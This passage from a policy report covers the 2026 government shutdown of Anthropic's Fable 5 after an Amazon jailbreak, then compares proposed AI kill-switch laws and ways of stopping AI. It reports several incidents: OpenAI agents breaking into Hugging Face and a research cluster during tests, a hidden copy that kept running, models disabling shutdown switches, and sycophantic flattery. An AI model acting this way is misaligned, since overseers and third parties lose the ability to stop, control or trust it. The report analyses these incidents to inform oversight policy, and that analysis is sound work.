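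Some requests were switched to an older model automatically, but others failed. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), a trade article, reports that running sessions failed while new requests went to Opus 4.8. Willison's script received only an error message that recommended Opus 4.8. A business that called the model from a script like this had to change its software or have a fallback ready.

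### The government's concern

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but officials gave reporters their reasons. They argued that Anthropic itself had called models of this class too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, and that Amazon had found a way past those safeguards. One official told Axios that no other company's model had reached the same level, so none posed the same threat. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that White House officials described the controls as a last resort.

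The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the government had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier Mythos model, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

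Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment of Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court after refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor software weaknesses, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that because nobody can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would stop almost every new release in the industry. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

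Later tests supported Anthropic's technical argument. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents.

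Anthropic was probably right that this jailbreak added little danger. The government's more general worry is harder to dismiss, because on 12 June nobody could be sure that Amazon had found the worst jailbreak. Anthropic had disclosed at launch that the UK AI Security Institute, after only a brief test, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Cruise left its cars on the road despite similar uncertainty after one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian.

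But an export control was a poor fit for this danger. As written, the order left American criminals free to use the jailbreak. It also covered Mythos 5, whose users didn't need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already removed the hacking safeguards for them.

The legal basis was doubtful too. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. He cited a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to all foreigners. It is also unclear whether using a model online counts as receiving its technology, because the user sees answers but not the weights or code. The government could respond that someone can train a rival model on many of those answers.

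Such letters are fast because they skip the review by other departments that licence applications go through. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a congressional hearing in July that no such review had taken place and none was required. He said the decision was based on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call. Members of both parties questioned the bureau's approach, and several bills introduced in Congress since then would create a standing power to order shutdowns.

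### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had ended without a deal by Tuesday. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say are impossible at present.

Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of named organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered over 100, all US companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products and to GitHub Copilot the next day, and Anthropic promised to restore it on the main cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

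By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. This is a much narrower measure than a worldwide shutdown, and Anthropic already had the system it needed, since Fable 5 could send suspicious requests to Opus 4.8 from the start. A crude version that sent almost every request involving software security to Opus 4.8 might have contained the problem within days. It is unknown whether the government would have accepted that.

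Lutnick listed three conditions, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

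The company is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It asks four questions:

- How much more can an attacker do than with existing tools?
- For how many different kinds of attack does the technique work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- How easily can someone else find or obtain it?

An agreed scale would have let both sides argue on 12 June about how Amazon's technique scored, and not only about each other's seriousness, but it might not have settled the dispute. By Anthropic's account, the technique would score low on the first two questions. It might score higher on the others, because it took little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Somebody would still have to decide what total score justifies a shutdown, and most of the companies drafting the scale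 sell models themselves.

### What customers lost

The best-documented disruption was at companies that resell access. Requests to Fable 5 through the web-hosting company Netlify were failing when it posted a notice at 4:25 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, more than six hours after Willison's cut-off. Netlify marked the incident resolved on Monday, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), although the model was still off.

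Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed the order had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business. Legion employed developers in Canada, so it could have lost some access even if Anthropic had found a way to exclude only foreigners. The claim of "existential" harm is hard to accept without more evidence, because the older Claude models remained available and Legion was still building Fable 5 into its products, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Still, a small company may well have promised customers something that only the newest model could do.

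Legion blamed the government, not Anthropic, and a claim against Anthropic would have been difficult. *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article written by a law firm for the British industry group NEPIC, quotes Anthropic's standard terms. They let Anthropic suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the customer's losses. The customers with the least influence over the decision therefore had little prospect of compensation.

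The recommended fallback, Opus 4.8, also had errors. Anthropic logged some at 10:03 p.m. on 12 June, four minutes after Willison lost Fable 5 (IsDown, 2026). On 17 June Opus 4.8 and another older model, Sonnet 4.6, were unreliable for two hours (Pingoru's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8*, 2026), and several Claude models had errors again on 23 June. Customers switching from Fable 5 may have added to the load, but Anthropic doesn't give that as a cause in its notices, and its models had also had errors almost every day in the week before the order. Either way, an older model from the same supplier is a weak backup, because one fault can affect both.

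### Planning for the next shutdown

Much of the advice that followed came from law firms and from companies with something to sell, but some of it addresses problems that arose in June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends finding every tool that calls the model, including those that reach it through another supplier. It also recommends checking where a company's software sends requests when the model is unavailable, and whether the company's own rules and promises to customers allow the substitute. The law firm writing for NEPIC recommends testing a plan for working without the AI service, which might mean using another supplier, older software or manual work.

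A rough calculation shows what preparation is worth. Suppose a business gives a model 1,000 tasks a day, the model disappears for 18 days, and a substitute fails on 5% of the tasks:

| Preparation | Time to switch | Tasks lost while switching | Tasks the substitute fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No substitute | – | 18,000 | – | 18,000 |
| Substitute found after the shutdown | 2 days | 2,000 | 800 | 2,800 |
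| Substitute tested in advance | 1 hour | about 40 | about 900 | about 940 |

Having any substitute prevents most of the loss. Testing it in advance prevents about two thirds of the remaining loss. Once it has been tested, its quality matters far more than the speed of the switch.

A business should choose a second supplier according to the risk it is worried about. Another American company's model would have protected it in June, when the order named only Anthropic. But an official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration, so two leading American models could be withdrawn at once. An older model is less likely to be covered by such an order and is good enough for many routine jobs. A business can also run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own machines. No supplier can then switch it off remotely, but the business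 has to maintain and secure it.

### Harder systems to stop

Anthropic showed that a developer can withdraw a popular hosted model worldwide in one evening. Customers never had the weights and sent their requests to machines run by Anthropic and a few cloud companies, so those companies only had to stop processing the requests. The government could not shut the model down itself. It depended on Anthropic obeying a letter that the company considered wrong and that lawyers considered doubtful. It would have had much more difficulty with a developer that refused or was based in another country.

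Blocking requests also left the weights intact, so Fable 5 could return within a day of the government's permission. If a thief had already copied the weights, the shutdown would have cut off every legitimate user and left the thief with a working model. An open-weight model might have thousands of copies outside its developer's control. The State of AI reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, used the June shutdown to advertise that nobody could centrally switch off its models.

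Fable 5 was also not causing an emergency. It answered requests, and it stopped when the servers refused them. A delay of 4 hours and 38 minutes could be far too long with agents like OpenAI's in July, which gained control of a research cluster within hours. An operator would also have to find whatever the agents had left on other people's machines.

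## Proposals to let governments order an AI shutdown

In June 2026 the US government forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline using an export control that was poorly suited to the danger. Members of Congress and the governor of California have since proposed giving governments direct power to order an AI shutdown. None of the proposals had become law by late November.

### California's vetoed shutdown clause

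California's legislature passed a kill-switch requirement in 2024 as part of SB 1047. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The early deadline made sense because a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 left the requirement out.

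The clause covered only the ability to stop a model and gave officials no power to decide when to stop one. A government that wants to order shutdowns needs both, because a company cannot obey without a working switch and may choose not to use one if the decision is left to it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in the House on 23 July 2026. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* linked the bill to OpenAI's admission two days earlier of its part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, before the public knew of the break-in. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) gives a more general reason for the bill, that companies are deploying increasingly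 advanced and autonomous systems.

The bill covers a company if it operates an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, offers that system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A laboratory that has not sold anything yet would therefore be exempt, however capable its model. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could change these definitions every year.

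Covered companies would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one ability or moving dependent services to an older version. The bill calls these "deployment corrections", the term O'Brien and colleagues used for their list in 2023.

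DHS could give an order after any of these incidents, unless it happened during red-teaming (adversarial testing) or other structured testing:

- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
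- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* describes this as a power to shut down deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. The bill's text is broader, because three of the four incidents it lists can happen without any harm and the last is very loosely worded. For example, one could argue that GPT-4o was pursuing an unintended goal when it flattered people in April 2025.

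The secretary of homeland security would decide after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to carry it out, keep the model's weights and activity records, and tell users how the order might affect them. DHS would then check that the company had obeyed, with an inspection if necessary.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a company that lost its appeals might stay shut down indefinitely.

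### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a rival bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day. The bill is mostly about safety plans and audits, but one section lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model. It applies to anyone who has trained such a model, whatever their revenue.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
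|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage |
| Length of the order | No limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the secretary can renew |
| Appeal to the department | Within 48 hours, with an answer in 5 days | Within 10 days, with a hearing and decision in 30 |
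| Appeal to a court | Within 60 days | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Penalty for defying the order | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations |

The FRONTIER Act gives a company much more information than Anthropic received in June. Every order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. If the company could remove the danger itself, the order must also explain how. At a hearing, the secretary must justify the order. The government must publish final orders, with sensitive details removed.

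Provisional orders are the bill's weak point. The secretary can issue one on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger is too urgent to allow it, and it can last 45 days, two and a half times as long as Fable 5 was unavailable. Courts could not review the order in the ordinary way while it was in force, or at any later point if the secretary let it lapse without issuing a final order. The bill does stop the secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts.

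The bill would also help prevent a repeat of June. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. They could still act outside it by citing another reason, such as the risk that a foreign intelligence service would use the model.

### Which events would justify an order

The two bills would often give different answers:

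| Event | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test | Probably no order, because of the exception for testing | An order only if a catastrophe seems to be impending |
| Researchers get round Fable 5's safeguards | Probably no order, because no listed incident has happened | An order only if a catastrophe seems to be impending |
| A customer's agent secretly switches off its monitoring, and nobody is hurt | Order possible | An order only if a catastrophe seems to be impending |
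| A hospital's AI system makes an error that kills 12 patients | Order possible | An order only if many more people are in danger |

The AI Kill Switch Act makes an exception for testing, so that a company does not risk a shutdown for deliberately provoking bad behaviour in a laboratory. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also taking a test. The government could argue that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, and the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. However, it sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so OpenAI would have a good defence. A better exception would end as soon as the system affected anybody outside the test.

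The FRONTIER Act has no such exception for emergency orders, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the emergency power applies only when the risk is catastrophic. An agent that broke into one company after another, doing modest damage each time, might never reach that threshold. To give officials early warning, the bill would require the largest developers to employ a licensed auditor, who would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

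### Progress in Congress

Both bills went to committees, which many bills never leave. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a separate kill switch bill on 16 September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on it or on two other AI bills.

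Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader law. Their draft would have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also have involved the federal courts, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026, Reuters). By the end of September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators would introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

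House members made more proposals in November. On the 19th, three representatives released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The same article reports that an updated FRONTIER Act would penalise near misses and require companies to report more kinds of incident.

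### California's report of November 2026

On 18 September 2026, two years after his veto, Newsom signed an executive order directing state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. Five days later he named four experts to advise on the work, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists an emergency shut-off for frontier models among the ideas they would consider.

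The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It makes three connected recommendations about shutdowns:

- Developers of large AI systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency.
- They would need verified protocols for containing a dangerous model.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

The first two may matter more than the third. The federal AI Kill Switch Act requires a company to "maintain" a shutdown capability but does not require drills. It also waives penalties for a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, and the run continued for about two and a half hours. Under the bill, a company in that position could avoid any penalty by repairing the switch within 30 days. If the company had to demonstrate the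 switch in advance, it might find the fault before an emergency.

The state's power would be a last resort. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article, explains that the power would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. This avoids unnecessary orders to companies that are already acting, but legislators will have to define refusal. In January, xAI first put part of Grok's image editing behind a paywall, then added a filter five days later. It never refused to act, but its first measure left the problem largely unsolved. A fixed deadline for stopping the harmful behaviour would be easier to enforce than a rule about refusals.

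A shutdown order that takes effect immediately has to come before any full court review. Legislators could require a judge's approval first, but even an urgent hearing might take hours, and OpenAI's agents gained control of a research cluster within five and a half hours of the first alert. Legislators could instead let the order take effect at once and lapse after three days unless a judge extended it. The company would then lose at most three days to a bad order, compared with 45 under the FRONTIER Act.

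The report's other recommendations would help officials decide whether to use the power. Companies would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The state would license the auditors who test models and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. An auditor who wants to keep a customer may be reluctant to report that the customer's kill switch failed.

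According to the Governor of California, the state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Such limits go well beyond an emergency shutdown, because the state could restrict research before anything had gone wrong.

Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority" when he takes office in January. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December. AVERI, a non-profit that works on independent audits, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That article draws on the governor's press releases, so it is a poor guide to how much opposition a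 bill would face.

Congress could also undo some of this work. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, independent audits or incident reports. It does not mention state shutdown orders, so California might keep its emergency power but lose the audits and early reports it would use to decide when to act. The updated version reportedly treats federal law as a minimum that states can exceed, which would be much less of a problem for California.

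### Stopping AI beyond the developer's servers

A shutdown order works best when a cooperative company runs the model on machines it can reach, as in June. If the company refuses, or the AI has spread to other machines, officials would need one of these measures:

| Measure | What it could stop | What else it would interrupt | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a data centre | Everything the AI does from that building | All other work in the building | Yes, operators can already cut the network or the power |
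| Chips that need a regular licence | Unlicensed work on those chips, even if their owner objects | All work on the chips if the licensing system fails | Only in part. The full scheme is a proposal |
| Revoking an agent's credentials | Anything the agent needs those logins to do | The agent's legitimate tasks | Yes, as a commercial product |
| Cutting networks or power worldwide | Most of what an AI could do online | Hospitals, payments, transport and almost everything else | Only as a plan |

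**Data centres.** The operator of a data centre can disconnect the building from the internet or cut its power. Disconnecting it leaves the machines running but stops the AI from reaching anything outside. It also preserves the machines' working memory, which may include useful evidence. Cutting the power also stops the AI's work inside the building, but erases that memory.

A popular model runs in many data centres at once. If it used a tenth of the machines in each of 20 buildings, disconnecting all 20 would stop nine times as much unrelated work as AI work, and missing one building would leave a copy running. Operators would do far less damage if they knew which machines ran the model and stopped only those. OpenAI did not have a complete list of such machines in July, and found another running version six days after it thought it had shut everything down.

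Neither federal bill clearly covers every data centre. A cloud company that earns enough from offering a model to customers might fall under the AI Kill Switch Act, but one that only rents out machines probably would not. A FRONTIER Act order would bind anyone who knew about it and helped the developer continue.

Under the Center for a New American Security's plan for licensed chips, a government could stop a chip by withholding its next licence, even if the chip's owner refused to cooperate. How quickly the chip stopped would depend on how long each licence lasts.

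Suppose that licences last 30 days and that the chips' renewal dates are evenly spread. Ten days after the government stops issuing licences, two thirds of the chips are still running. The average chip takes 15 days to stop, which is far too slow for an emergency. One-hour licences cut the average to half an hour, but an hour-long failure of the licensing system would then stop every chip, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. That would give attackers a strong reason to target the system. Chips already in use could also keep running without licences unless the mechanism could be added to them.

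**Agents' credentials.** An agent needs passwords or access tokens to read a company's files, send emails or change software. MuleSoft's product can block these credentials for one agent without stopping anything else, which makes this the least disruptive of the four measures. Blocking works only for credentials the company controls. OpenAI's staff revoked their agents' credentials in early July, but the agents later broke into Hugging Face with stolen ones. Only the owner of a stolen password can cancel it, so the company has to warn the owner quickly.

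**Worldwide measures.** Gruetzemacher's plan for catastrophes ends with shutting down networks and cutting electrical power. Doing either worldwide would require nearly every government to cooperate, including some that might doubt the danger or hope to benefit by staying online. A network shutdown would also hamper the people responding, who need the network to trace copies of the AI, warn its victims and coordinate repairs. Nobody can test either measure at full scale, and both would cause enormous harm, so they would be reasonable only against a worse danger.

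**Open-weight copies.** No shutdown order can reliably stop a model whose weights the public has already downloaded, because the developer cannot control copies on other people's computers, so the last reliable opportunity to prevent harm is before release. The AI Kill Switch Act directs DHS to consider how a company releases its weights, but this would not give the developer control over those copies. A FRONTIER Act order would automatically cover modified versions of a model, and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not avoid the order by making small changes. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly help them. Governments could ask hosting companies to remove the files, which would slow their spread. But if 10,000 people had the weights and the authorities reached 99% of them, 100 working copies would remain,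 and anyone with one could share it again.

### Abuse of power

A government that can switch off an AI model could use that power to punish a critic or favour a competitor. Some observers thought this had happened in June. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has limited protection against such misuse. The secretary must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement, and is also the first to hear the company's appeal. The secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill doesn't require the government to publish it.

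Supporters can reply that the government evidently has the power already. In June it used an export letter that gave no technical reasons, and it held no hearing. A law that requires evidence, sets time limits and forbids other routes to a shutdown would give companies more protection than they have now. Anthropic itself asked for a transparent process set out in law. This is a good argument for something like the FRONTIER Act but a weaker one for the AI Kill Switch Act, which would add a new power and leave the old one in place.

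Lawmakers could also give the decision to a less political body. A proposed California ballot initiative would let a commission issue emergency orders to prevent imminent catastrophic harm, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. Commissioners with fixed terms would have less reason to please a governor. But the commission would also register AI companies, certify them every year and sometimes delay improvements to their models, so it would have far more power over the industry than it needs to handle emergencies.

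### Mistakes under uncertainty

Officials will often have to decide before anyone knows how dangerous a model is. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that applying phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" takes judgement, and that the summaries of the proposals do not specify what evidence would be enough. The Bureau of AI is right that this gives officials a lot of discretion, but a precise list of triggers would miss dangers that nobody had predicted. The FRONTIER Act offers a reasonable compromise by requiring the commerce department, before it issues a final order, to apply any methods the commerce secretary has published for assessing the danger.

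A simple calculation helps to show when an uncertain danger justifies a stop. An order is worthwhile if

chance of disaster × chance that the stop prevents it × harm of the disaster > cost of the stop

Suppose that a shutdown costs users and the company $50 million a day and has a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. The table gives the lowest chance of disaster that would justify an order:

| Harm of the disaster | One-day stop | 18-day stop |
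|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Even if a $1 billion disaster were otherwise certain, an 18-day stop would cost $900 million and save only $500 million on average. A one-day stop needs much weaker evidence, if a day is long enough to do something useful, such as adding a crude filter. Officials should therefore be more willing to order short stops than long ones, and should require stronger evidence for each extension.

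Officials also have to find out about the danger in time. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident, which is too long for an emergency power to be much use. Even California's 48-hour deadline would start only once the company had discovered the incident, and in July OpenAI took eight days to discover one.

### Services that depend on the model

A shutdown order affects customers who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses would struggle to keep operating. The more hospitals, banks and public services rely on a few models, the more harm an order would do, and the more reluctant officials would be to issue one.

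Both federal bills allow for a narrower order. DHS would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing its rules, and it could require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup system or an older version. The commerce secretary could restrict a model only for certain users or purposes. For example, an order could stop the public from using a model to write software while letting a hospital keep using it for patients' records.

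This would work only if the company knew which customers were essential. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in June, and sorting them by how badly they need a model would be harder. A list of priority customers, like the one in O'Brien and colleagues' scenario, would have to exist beforehand. Many companies would ask to be on it, and each addition would give attackers another account worth stealing.

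### Companies that would rather not stop

The opposite worry is that companies will keep running a dangerous system unless they are forced to stop. Cruise kept its cars on the road for more than three weeks after one dragged a pedestrian. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July without explaining why its agents had taken over a shared service. Even a careful company has a reason to wait for more evidence before stopping, because its customers may leave for a competitor that doesn't stop. An order that covered every company with the same problem would remove much of the risk of losing customers this way.

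OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 without a government order, but those pauses are weak evidence of what a company would do if its best-selling model were dangerous. They mainly affected training and testing, and cost the companies less than withdrawing a popular product would have.

The proposed fines would deter small companies more than large ones. A company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so a daily fine of $20 million would soon ruin it. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. If a shutdown order would stop most of its sales, that company could make more money by defying the order and paying the fine. The FRONTIER Act's prison sentences are a better deterrent for such a company, because its executives cannot treat them as a business expense.

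A shutdown power could also make companies more secretive, since reporting an incident could lead the government to shut down their model. Both federal bills keep some of what companies tell the government confidential, which protects companies from bad publicity but not from an order. The AI Kill Switch Act also directs DHS to consider voluntary disclosure when it sets a fine. Lawmakers could go further and promise not to issue an order to a company that reports promptly and contains the problem itself, unless its own measures fail.

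A company that wants to obey a shutdown order may still find that its switch does not work. Semafor notes that AI models have tried to avoid shutdown, including by disabling the switch. Anyone running a shutdown drill should therefore confirm from outside the system that it has stopped.
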